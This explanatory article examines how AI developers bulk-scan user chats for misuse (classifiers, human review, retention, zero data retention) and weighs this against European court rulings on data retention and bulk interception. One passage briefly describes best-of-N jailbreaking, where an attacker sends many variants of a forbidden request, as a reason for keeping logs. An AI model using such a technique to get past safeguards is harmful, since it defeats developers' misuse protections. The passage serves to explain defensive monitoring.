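# Limits on AI developers' bulk monitoring of user conversations for misuse

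## How AI developers monitor conversations

Bulk monitoring is the automated scanning of all or nearly all users' conversations with an AI model, without prior reason to suspect any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all do it in some form. They are looking for the small number of people who want help with malware, fraud, weapons, child abuse or an attack. To find them, the software also has to scan everyone else's conversations, which often include things people would not put in a letter, such as their symptoms, their debts or thoughts of leaving a marriage.

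European judges have for years heard similar cases against governments that wanted to store records of everyone's phone calls, or search the internet traffic crossing their borders, to find a few criminals and spies. Whether the judges' reasoning applies to an AI company depends partly on what happens to a conversation after the user sends it.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose someone with an ordinary consumer account tells a chatbot that a former manager ruined their career, and asks how to find out where the manager parks at night. The user may be writing a crime novel or venting, or may really intend to find the manager.

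The message goes first to a set of classifiers, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that score a conversation for signs of a given kind of misuse. OpenAI's consumer help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, the model's answers and uploaded files as the material its tools check. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, describes the tools, which include classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before giving a verdict) and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal images.

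Anthropic makes its classifiers from Claude by giving the model specific instructions or training it further. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm while the main conversation continues. They must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's input and output, without using too much computing power or penalising too many harmless users.

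After a high score, the developer can change or block the answer before the user reads it. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing guidance that the model receives with the user's message, so that Claude handles the request more cautiously. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and may also prevent the user from sharing the chat.

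A block is weak evidence about the user who encounters it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the company's detection models miss some misuse and produce false positives, flagging conversations that involve no misuse.

The question about the parking space might not be blocked but still be flagged, which means the conversation may break the developer's rules and needs further review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of this review. The company's reviewers assess the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, because a message that looks harmless alone can look different in context. A reviewer will probably close the case if the user's other chats contain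 half a crime novel, but will keep it open if they contain questions about buying a gun. This context protects the novelist from a wrongful ban, but the reviewer has to read the novel to get it.

Anthropic automates part of this wider search with a technique it calls hierarchical summarization, which condenses each interaction into a short summary and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. It applies the technique to possible hacking and to sessions in which Claude operates a computer. The technique can reveal, for example, a propaganda operation whose individual posts look ordinary. Anthropic's staff also compare an account's activity with typical usage and investigate unusual spikes.

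A separate Anthropic tool, Clio, sorts conversations into broad topics to show how people use Claude overall. The paper *Clio* (2024) reports that users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team of people could meaningfully analyse. People therefore look at the small part that software has picked out.

OpenAI's reviewers may dismiss a case as low risk, escalate it for closer review, or find a violation or a sign that the user could carry out violence. OpenAI says their access to user information is limited, confined to secure systems and subject to confidentiality rules. In its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says its human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. Google sets a higher threshold for software developers who build on Gemini. Under its *Abuse monitoring* policy, a project may go to manual review if it consistently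 shows suspicious activity.

Most cases that end in a penalty stay between the company and the user. OpenAI weighs the severity of the violation, the user's record and any legal requirements. On its consumer help page, it describes bans as rare and reserved for egregious behaviour, though it may also close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Anthropic can warn users, or slow down, suspend or terminate their accounts. Google warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people also holds their email and photographs. All three companies accept appeals, which go to the company that imposed the penalty.

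In rare cases, developers report what they find to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and Anthropic has committed to reporting child sexual abuse material and cases of children at imminent risk.

### Who may read what

The companies give themselves broad permission to monitor consumers' conversations. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, provides for "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent misuse. "Content" covers prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from other services the user has connected.

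OpenAI does not ask users to consent to this monitoring. Where no specific law requires it, OpenAI relies mainly on "legitimate interests", a legal ground in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that directly binds companies handling personal data. This ground lets a company process data for a real need of its own or of others, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh that need. Google invokes the same ground for safety work in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers.

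Google's consumer terms also allow people to read chats for reasons unrelated to suspected misuse. Reviewers, some employed by outside contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats to judge the quality of the answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors receive them, and it advises users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Users can stop this kind of review for future chats by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but safety review, which also involves human reviewers, continues regardless.

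Anthropic similarly lets consumers decide whether it may train models on their chats. But if a safety classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may still use it to enforce its rules, improve its detection models or do safety research, according to its page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The protections described on that page, such as removing the user's ID before any review and limiting access to a few staff, apply to chats that users have agreed to share for training.

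Business customers live under different rules. OpenAI's European policy leaves out content that the company processes for them, which separate contracts govern. Many of these customers reach the models through an API, an interface that lets a firm's own software send prompts and receive answers. Some get terms that no consumer has:

- Google exempts cloud customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review by default when they use Google's own models.
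- For certain organisations that used to have a no-storage arrangement, Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that none of its staff can read stored conversations by default. Only a small set of approved reviewers can open one, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.
- In September 2026 Anthropic went further in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announcing a system in which flags go to the customer and the customer's own employees examine them.

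Anthropic designed that last system with more than a hundred businesses, including a group made up of the security chiefs of the largest American banks. The firmest written limits on who may read a conversation have gone to customers with enough bargaining power to negotiate them, while individual users accept the standard terms.

All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, in which they often write that staff "may" review conversations or that the company "may" log them. Such wording sets out the most a company allows itself to do, and is a poor guide to how many conversations a person opens in a given week.

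### Scanning everyone, keeping everything

The pipeline's first pass, by the classifiers, is bulk monitoring because it covers harmless and harmful conversations alike. Monitoring after a flag is closer to targeted monitoring, which means scanning or keeping only conversations that meet a stated criterion linked to a risk. Anthropic's "enhanced safety filters" are a small example. The company may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who have repeatedly broken the rules, and it lifts the stricter setting after a period with few or no violations.

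Scanning also differs from retention, which means keeping conversations, or data derived from them, after the model has answered. A company can scan everything and keep very little. For most of its own models, Google's cloud service runs safety classifiers and may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers detect suspicious activity. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models, it logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, unless the model's maker has approved an exemption. The scanning is automated in both cases, but the second also creates a record of innocent conversations that somebody could later search, leak or demand in court.

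Under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for approved business customers, the developer scans prompts and answers but does not store them after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems check each ZDR interaction separately. The one standing exception to the no-storage rule is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

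Developers have a practical reason to keep more data, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A system that scans each message and then discards it will have trouble noticing the series. For that reason, Anthropic began in June 2026 to require business customers who wanted its most capable models to accept 30 days of data storage, including customers that previously had zero data retention (ZDR).

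In August, OpenAI previewed a method for finding patterns across interactions without letting its staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. In its developer documentation, however, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models and customers and to keep encrypted logs instead, closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. Anthropic changed its own policy on September 1, after what PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* described as concerns from enterprise users. The new plan still involves storing conversations, but customers can hold them in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans them.

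### The courts and their test

Two courts make the final rulings in Europe on when a state may monitor everyone. One is the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, the highest authority on EU law. Much of its work is answering questions that national judges send it during a case, and courts in all 27 member states must follow its answers.

The EU's main text on this subject is the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 adds a right to the protection of personal data. Anyone who processes such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with either consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law. An independent authority must check that they comply. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact.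 It must also be proportionate, which means that it must be necessary and must serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights.

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is not an EU body. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of 1950 that now covers 46 states, the United Kingdom and Turkey among them. People can bring a case there against a state once they have run out of remedies at home. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and the court has long read "correspondence" to include phone calls and email. A public authority may interfere with the right only in accordance with the law, and only where that is necessary in a democratic society for one of a list of aims, such as national security or the prevention of crime. (The numbering is a nuisance. Article 8 of the Charter is about personal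 data, while Article 8 of the Convention corresponds roughly to Article 7 of the Charter.)

In law, an interference is any act that limits a protected right and therefore needs justification. Many interferences are lawful. Whether one is lawful usually depends on the proportionality test, which both courts use but word somewhat differently.

For example, after thieves take six phones from a school's changing rooms in one term, the head teacher might want staff to search every pupil's bag at the gate each afternoon.

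1. **Legal basis.** Before reaching proportionality, a judge would ask whether any rule allows the search, and whether pupils and parents can read it and know what to expect.
2. **Legitimate aim.** Stopping theft easily qualifies.
3. **Suitability.** The search has to help. If the thieves carry the phones out in their coat pockets, the plan fails here.
4. **Necessity.** If lockers would prevent the thefts about as well, the head must buy lockers, because a milder measure would do the job.
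5. **Balance.** Suppose that lockers do not work. The judge still has to weigh a handful of phones against eight hundred pupils showing a teacher their diaries and medicines every day.

The head could lose at the last step and then propose a narrower plan. Staff would search only the bags of pupils who were in the changing room when a phone disappeared. They would write down nothing else they found, and someone other than the head would have to approve each search. The thefts might continue longer, but far fewer pupils would have to open their bags.

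An AI company differs from a school or a spy agency in that its users chose the service and its own model is the other party to the conversation. The company can also access the full text of what people write, which is more than many of the disputed government schemes collected. If a government may not keep or search everyone's messages without safeguards, there is a question about what should limit a company that scans every conversation.

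## What the EU Court of Justice decided about indiscriminate data retention

The Court of Justice (CJEU) has answered part of that question, mostly in cases about records of communications rather than their content. Traffic data shows who contacted whom, when, for how long and by what means. Location data shows roughly where a phone was, usually from the mast it connected to. Phone and internet companies generate both as they run their networks. EU law generally required the companies to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer needed it to carry or bill for a call. Governments wanted the companies to keep the records longer in case the police needed them.

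### The directive that covered almost everyone

In 2006, after the train bombings in Madrid and the attacks on London's transport system, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive. It required member states to make phone and internet companies store their customers' traffic and location data for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could consult the data when investigating serious crime. The directive did not cover the content of calls and messages. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the directive in Dublin, and the provincial government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals challenged it in Austria. Both national courts referred the cases to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

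In *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014), the CJEU declared the whole directive invalid. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that stored records would help investigators, even though some criminals would use channels the directive did not cover. In the terms of the school-bag example, the directive passed the tests of aim and suitability but failed the test of necessity.

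The directive's main fault was that it applied to all users, all common means of electronic communication and all traffic data, with no distinction or exception that reflected the aim of fighting serious crime. It covered people whose conduct had no link to serious crime, "even an indirect or remote one". It made no exception for people whose communications national law protects as professional secrets, such as lawyers and their clients. It also did not limit storage to a particular period, area or group of people likely to be involved in a serious offence.

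Since 2016 the Court has called retention "general and indiscriminate" when a law makes companies keep the data of practically all users without requiring any connection between those data and the threat that justifies the law. A law can still fall into this category if it has a few exemptions or a short storage period. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), reports that some national authorities have called their regimes "targeted" merely because they limit how long companies keep the data. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, does not accept that reading of the case law.

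The directive also set no objective limit on which officials could consult the data, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. It let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the records, and did not ensure that companies irreversibly destroyed them when the retention period ended. Because the judges listed all these faults together, governments could still hope that the court would uphold an equally broad law with better safeguards.

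### Why storage counts even if nobody looks

The Court had already ruled in 2014 that a law interferes with people's rights when it makes a company store data about their private lives, and that there is a further interference when the authorities consult the data. Storage is an interference even if no official ever looks at the data, whether or not the information is sensitive or the person has suffered any inconvenience.

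The Court objected to indiscriminate retention mainly because the records, taken together, may allow "very precise conclusions" about people's private lives, including their daily habits, movements and social relationships. If a woman phones an oncology clinic, her sister ten minutes later, and a hospice the following week, anyone with the list of calls can guess what has happened without hearing them. An official, a dishonest employee or a thief might draw such conclusions for as long as the records exist.

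The judges also thought that storing and using people's data without telling them would probably make them feel constantly watched, and might affect how freely they communicated. They cited no study of whether this happens, but their argument based on what the records reveal does not depend on it.

Strict rules on access therefore cannot justify storage that was too broad to begin with. Some members of a European Commission expert group on police access to data have suggested targeting access instead of retention. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, the Meijers Committee, a group of Dutch legal experts, strongly opposes this because safeguards on access do not make up for missing safeguards on retention. If the same reasoning applied to an AI company, it would have to justify keeping users' conversations even if it promised that staff rarely open them.

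### National laws after the directive

The 2014 judgment struck down the EU directive but left national retention laws in force. Tele2, a telecoms operator in Sweden, announced the day after the judgment that it would stop storing the data, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to resume. EU Law Radar's *Case C-203/15, Tele2 Sverige* explains that the Swedish rules now rested on an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. That directive protects the confidentiality of communications but lets member states make exceptions for purposes such as national security and fighting crime. In Britain, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a 2014 act that let the Home Secretary order operators to keep communications records for up to 12 months.

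The Court decided the two cases together in December 2016. It reasoned that the ePrivacy Directive made confidentiality the rule, and that a state that routinely stored everyone's traffic and location data had made retention the rule when it should be the exception. Such a general scheme would be unlawful even with better safeguards on access to the data. *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, also explains that states could still require targeted retention solely to fight serious crime, with limits on the kinds of data, the means of communication and the people affected.

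Governments then argued that national security was different because the EU treaties leave it to each member state. The Court of Justice considered this argument in a case that Privacy International, a London campaign group, had brought against the British intelligence agencies. Under the Telecommunications Act 1984, ministers had directed operators to hand over traffic and location data in bulk, which the agencies stored and searched.

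In October 2020 the Court held that EU law applies whenever a state makes a communications company process data, whatever the state's purpose. It does not apply in the same way when an agency collects the data itself without imposing a duty on a company. The Court also ruled that the British scheme went beyond what was strictly necessary, even for national security, because it gave the agencies the data of everyone who used the networks, including people with no connection to any threat.

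On the same day, the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made companies store traffic and location data for a year. The lead challenger was La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association. According to eucrim, a European criminal-law journal, the national courts had asked whether the earlier case law deprived states of a tool they considered necessary for security and crime-fighting. The Court again rejected general retention as a routine precaution, but this time it specified several measures that states could take.

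### The scale of 2020

The more a type of data reveals about someone, the more serious the threat must be before a state can make companies keep it.

| What companies may have to keep | About whom | Least serious aim that suffices | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic and location data | Everyone | National security | The state faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable; the order has a time limit, renewable if the threat persists; a court or independent body can review it with binding effect |
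| Traffic and location data | People or places that meet objective, non-discriminatory criteria | Serious crime | Only for as long as strictly necessary; renewable |
| Traffic and location data that companies already hold ("quick freeze") | People whose data could help to solve a particular offence | Serious crime | A specific order with a time limit, open to court review |
| IP addresses, the numbers that identify the source of an internet connection | Everyone | Serious crime | Only for as long as strictly necessary |
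| Civil identity data, such as subscribers' names and addresses | Everyone | Any crime | No particular time limit |

The Court defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the basic interests of society, above all against terrorism. In an Irish murder case in April 2022, it held that even particularly serious crime is not a national-security threat. Authorities may use stored data for a more important purpose than the one it was kept for, but not for a less important one, so police investigating a crime cannot use records that companies kept under a terrorism order. The Court permits automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only in response to national-security threats.

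In September 2022 the Court of Justice also ruled against a milder German law on general retention, which SpaceNet, an internet provider, and Telekom Deutschland had challenged. The law required companies to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, far shorter periods than the old directive required. It left out email and the websites people visited, and exempted certain counselling lines. The court found that the law still covered nearly the whole population without any link to a crime, and that a few weeks of such records were enough to build a detailed profile of someone's life.

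### The complaint that the rules are unworkable

Police often learn whose data they need only after a crime. If walkers find a body in a quiet rural district, police will have had no grounds to order targeted retention there the month before. A quick freeze preserves only what the phone company has not already deleted. According to a companion briefing, *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), Eurojust and Europol, the EU's police agency, warn that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive. Estonia calls the Court's targeted alternatives technically impractical. Slovakia argues that the law favours privacy over the rights of crime victims, and France has argued that the Court's reading is incompatible with national security. All 15 member states that answered a Council survey in 2025 considered targeted retention insufficient.

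The advocate general in the Irish case (an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide) had already told the CJEU (2021) that the dispute showed, "once again", the concern its case law was causing in some member states. A 2023 French Senate report doubted some people's explanation that the judges know too little about police work, since about 20 governments had described their practical needs to the Court in its most important retention cases.

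Governments have struggled to produce evidence of how much the retained records help. When researchers working for the Commission asked law enforcement bodies in 2020 how often the records had been decisive, the bodies could not supply reliable figures, although interviews suggested that the data sometimes helped indirectly. The courts have not insisted on figures. In a Slovenian case in 2024, the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that tracing telecommunications traffic could be of considerable importance, while conceding that no empirical data showed this.

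Mildebrath and González Vidal describe one 2026 academic study, covering 11 member states between 2000 and 2019, that did find a benefit. It reported that crime fell significantly after countries introduced retention, though only after at least a year. Crime apparently fell because people felt watched and were deterred, not because arrests and prosecutions increased. The finding supports the governments' claim that retention works, but the benefit comes from the same feeling of surveillance that the Court counted as a harm in 2014.

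Germany has had no mandatory data retention in force since 2010, and Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general retention law for criminal investigations. Police in these countries rely on data that companies keep for business reasons or on orders to preserve particular data. These examples show that a modern police force can operate under the Court's rules, but not how many cases went unsolved. The Dutch government nevertheless now wants EU-wide retention, and the German cabinet has proposed making internet providers store IP addresses for three months.

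Other states have found the rules workable by stretching the exceptions to keep nearly everyone's data. The French authorities have affirmed a national-security threat continuously since 1994, which lets them keep general retention in place. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention plans*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) say that Denmark's national-security retention has also become permanent in practice, and that Belgium's geographical criteria for "targeted" retention cover almost the entire country. Both work for digital-rights organisations, Berthélémy for European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Lund for IT-Pol Denmark.

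### The Hadopi ruling: a retreat?

The Court relaxed its limits on data retention in April 2024, in a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net and other French associations. The case concerned Hadopi, the French authority that pursued people for sharing copyrighted films and music online. Agents for the rights holders collected the IP addresses of people offering files on sharing networks. Hadopi then asked internet providers which subscribers had used those addresses, and sent those subscribers warnings. Repeat offenders could be referred to a prosecutor, usually for a minor offence.

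Under the Court's 2020 ruling, states could require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses only to fight serious crime, and downloading a film is not serious crime. The Court nevertheless found that EU law could permit the French system. According to the CJEU's *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024), states may require general retention of IP addresses to fight any criminal offence, as long as the retention does not allow precise conclusions about a person's private life.

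To meet that condition, a company must keep IP addresses, civil identity data and other traffic and location data strictly apart, with a separation the Court calls "watertight". The system may link an IP address to a name when the authority asks, but without exposing the other data. A public body other than the one seeking the data must regularly check that the separation works. The judges reasoned that, with the data separated this way, an IP address on its own reveals little. They also gave weight to the fact that when someone commits an offence entirely online, the IP address may be the only lead, and without it such offenders might go unpunished.

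La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the ruling "a major U-turn" and said that European police forces had won the battle. Other accounts are more measured. The eucrim article *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* says the Court partly deviated from its strict approach. Jongsma's *The thorny issue of IP address retention and online copyright infringement* calls the decision "something of a reckoning" with earlier rulings that had seemed to limit IP-address retention severely. All the judges sat together, which EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) notes is rare, so the judgment does not reflect the view of only one chamber.

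The Court has retreated on IP addresses. A state can now have them stored to catch people who share films illegally; previously, the crime had to be serious. The Court still requires a more important aim when the stored data reveal more, but technical arrangements can now affect whether the storage is allowed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, insists that this reasoning cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data.

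Advocate General Maciej Szpunar disagrees in his opinion of 3 September 2026 on a 2022 Belgian law, under which telecoms companies keep traffic and location data to combat fraud and protect their networks. The storage period is 12 months, according to MLex (2026). According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar would allow general retention of all traffic and location data if companies kept the categories apart throughout and nobody could combine them. Part of his reasoning, Berthélémy and Lund report, is that the current scale forces companies to maintain several overlapping sets of data, one for each purpose, which increases the risk of breaches and misuse.

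Berthélémy and Lund reply that the complexity comes from the exceptions the Court has added since 2020, and that the Court could simplify the law by tightening it. The proposed separation may also be impractical. Detectives value traffic and location data largely because they can combine them to learn which phone was near the scene and whom its owner called afterwards. Keeping the data separate enough to protect privacy would remove much of that value, and lifting the separation whenever the police asked would weaken that protection.

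Szpunar found the Belgian law unlawful even under his more permissive test, because it did not require real separation and in some circumstances let providers decide which data they needed and how long to keep them. AI developers have similar discretion over conversations they store for safety. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by late November 2026.

A new EU law might settle some of this. According to a paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, most member states want a law that stays within the Court's limits, while others want to reassess what is necessary as technology and crime change. The Commission had suggested it could propose one by the end of June 2026. But in July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the Commission had not published the preparatory assessment, and that reservations in at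 least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain.

### Content and the essence of a right

The Court's 2020 scale does not cover the content of messages. When the Court has addressed content, it has applied the Charter's rule that no public interest can outweigh the essence, or core, of a right. If a court finds that a measure has damaged that essence, the measure fails, and the court does not consider how many crimes it might prevent.

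The leading case began when Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending users' data to the United States. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, intelligence agencies there could obtain the data on a large scale. Facebook relied on a European Commission decision known as Safe Harbour, which treated American companies that signed up to certain principles as safe recipients of European data. The Court of Justice struck the decision down in October 2015. It said that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

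The judges did not examine in detail how the American programmes worked, so the case establishes a firm principle but offers little guidance on what counts as generalised access.

A year earlier, the Court had found that the Data Retention Directive's interference was "particularly serious" but left the essence of the right intact, because the directive did not let the authorities learn the content of communications as such. Together, the two judgments support an argument for protecting conversations with an AI model more strictly than phone records. If a state must face a national-security threat before it can order the storage of everyone's call records, it should need at least as strong a reason to order the storage of everyone's conversations with a chatbot. The Hadopi solution would not help much. A company can keep IP addresses and locations in separate databases, but a single message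 to a chatbot may contain the user's illness, employer and home town.

The Court's own reasoning complicates this argument a little, because it said in 2016 that a profile built from traffic and location data is no less sensitive than the content of communications. Content therefore does not always reveal more. But when someone confides in a chatbot every day, it is hard to see how the text could reveal less than a list of the times they logged in.

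A more serious reply is that the developer, not the state, is collecting the data. In the retention cases, a law forced companies to store data for the authorities or hand it over, and the Schrems principle is about access by public authorities. An AI developer decides for itself what to scan and keep, its users chose the service, and it cannot arrest anyone. On this view, the judgments limit what a state may demand from a developer but do not settle what the developer may do on its own initiative.

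The reply is right about what the Court decided, but the risk the judges identified remains. A stored conversation reveals the same things whether a parliament or a company ordered the storage. The police can also ask for data that a company kept voluntarily, and most member states let their authorities preserve and use it. EDRi argues against a new retention law partly because the police can already obtain so much of this data. A developer that stores everyone's conversations for its own safety work may therefore give the police evidence that the Court would not have let the state order it to keep.

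## What the European Court of Human Rights decided about bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency itself taps channels that carry many people's communications, copies the traffic and searches it for anything of interest. The agency has the content of the messages from the start, so these cases are closer to the scanning of AI conversations than the disputes over phone records were.

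The court's leading judgment on bulk interception is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Journalists and human rights organisations brought the case after Edward Snowden's leaks indicated that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was tapping the undersea cables that carry international internet traffic. The Grand Chamber, the 17-judge panel that hears the court's most important cases, found unanimously that the British system violated the right to private life. It also held that a state may run a bulk interception system if its safeguards are good enough.

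### Four stages

Suppose a student in Leeds emails a cousin in Lisbon about a family wedding. The email leaves Britain on one of the roughly 100,000 channels, called bearers, that connect the global internet. This bearer is among the very small percentage that GCHQ tapped. The court divided bulk interception into four stages.

1. The agency intercepts the traffic and keeps it, at least briefly. It may filter out types of communication that are unlikely to matter.
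2. Computers apply selectors, the search terms that pick items out of the stream. A "strong selector", such as an email address, points to a particular person, while a "complex query" combines several criteria. If nothing matches, the system deletes the wedding email.
3. An analyst examines what did match. If the cousin's address is on the list, someone at GCHQ may now read about the seating plan.
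4. The agency keeps the material and uses it, perhaps in a report that it shares with other agencies or a foreign government.

The judges held that Article 8 of the Convention applies at every stage of bulk interception and that the intrusion grows as the process continues. They rejected the British government's argument that the only meaningful interference came when the agency selected a message for examination. But they also found that capturing messages and immediately discarding some of them is not "a particularly significant interference". Safeguards matter most at the end, when an analyst studies a particular person or reads what someone wrote.

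As the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out, the court no longer treats access to the data as a separate, further interference. The EU Court of Justice still does. Because the European Court of Human Rights sees interference as gradual, tight controls late in the process can more easily make up for broad collection at the beginning.

### Why the court permits it

Police tap the phones of people they already suspect, but intelligence agencies also want to find people they have never heard of, including terrorists and foreign hackers who change devices and identities to avoid detection. The court accepted that bulk interception is of "vital importance" for finding them. It relied partly on Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had studied a great deal of secret material and concluded that no alternative or combination of alternatives could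 replace bulk interception.

France and the Netherlands, which intervened in the case, added that bulk interception may intrude less than an ordinary wiretap. Officials are likely to examine nearly everything a wiretapped person says, whereas they never open most of what they collect in bulk.

The judges therefore dropped some of the requirements they had developed for wiretaps. A law on bulk interception does not have to list the offences that justify it or the categories of people it may affect, and the agency does not need reasonable suspicion against anyone before it starts collecting.

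The court instead requires what it calls "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess at each stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. States have wide discretion (a "margin of appreciation") in deciding whether they need bulk interception, but less in how they run it.

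### Eight matters, and where Britain failed

The court listed eight matters that national law must clearly define, and went through the British rules under each.

| What national law must define | The court's finding on Britain |
|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising bulk interception | Broad, covering national security, serious crime and related economic interests, but tolerable if other safeguards compensate |
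| Circumstances in which the agency may intercept a person's communications | Clear enough |
| Procedure for authorisation | Inadequate: a minister issued the warrants, and applications did not have to state the categories of selectors |
| Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Adequate except for the weak control of selectors and a ministerial certificate that described in very general terms what analysts could examine |
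| Precautions when sharing material | Adequate |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Adequate, though the law or official guidance should have included the shorter storage periods that the government disclosed in court |
| Supervision by an independent authority | Effective: a commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants in 2016 |
| Independent review afterwards | Robust: anyone who suspected interception could complain to a tribunal |

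Selectors were central to the United Kingdom's defeat because they determine which messages an analyst may open. The government said that GCHQ used many thousands of them and sometimes had to change them quickly, so no outside body could approve each one. The court accepted this but said that the warrant must at least name the types of selector. Before an analyst uses a selector linked to an identifiable person, somebody else in the agency must also check the reasons for using it.

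GCHQ's analysts recorded their reasons for using a selector by choosing text from a drop-down menu and adding their own explanation. The quality of these statements impressed the commissioner. But nobody had to approve a selector before an analyst used it. The court held that good supervision and a good tribunal could not make up for this and the other two failings.

The court required stronger protection for journalists, whose sources may stop talking if they fear exposure. An agency must get approval from a judge or another independent body before using search terms it knows are connected to a journalist.

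Sweden lost a parallel case on the same day, by 15 votes to 2. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish human rights organisation, feared that the state was intercepting its calls and emails. Sweden required advance approval for categories of selectors, which Britain did not. *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) mostly criticised the later stages of interception. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and provided no effective review afterwards. Sweden reformed the law in 2024, and according to the Council of Europe's *Sweden*, the committee of governments that checks compliance with judgments has closed the case.

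Neither country had to stop intercepting in bulk.

### Earlier cases and the judges who wanted more

Two earlier judgments had seemed to point towards stricter limits. The European Court of Human Rights' *Mass surveillance* (2024), a guide to its case law, summarises both.

*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) concerned a law that made mobile networks install equipment giving the police and secret services direct access to all calls. The Grand Chamber found fault with almost every part of the system, from the grounds for surveillance to the destruction of recordings. People could challenge an interception only if they could prove it had happened, and the state gave them no way to find out.

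In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the court considered an anti-terrorism law that let the government monitor virtually anyone in the country. The executive ordered the surveillance itself, without assessing whether it was strictly necessary. The judges accepted that governments would use "massive monitoring of communications" against terrorism, but found the safeguards inadequate.

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, in a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch*, accused the majority of abandoning this case law without good reason. He read *Szabó and Vissy* as requiring individual suspicion for every surveillance measure. Britain replied that suspicion cannot be a condition of a system designed to find unknown threats. He called this circular: the system could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion. He would allow searches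 only for communications to and from people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of serious offences or of harming national security. He also counted 23 European states that explicitly or implicitly prohibit untargeted bulk interception, and seven that practise it.

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but thought the court should have required stronger safeguards. They considered even the first stage of bulk interception a significant intrusion, because people who think the state is probably collecting their messages may change how they behave. They wanted a judge to approve selectors linked to individuals, since a colleague inside the agency could hardly be impartial.

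They also objected to the "global assessment", in which the court judges the system as a whole and lets a strong safeguard offset a weak one. In their view, a state that falls below a minimum standard should lose automatically. They added that a body asked to approve surveillance has to judge the request against the law's standards, so its approval protects nobody if those standards are vague.

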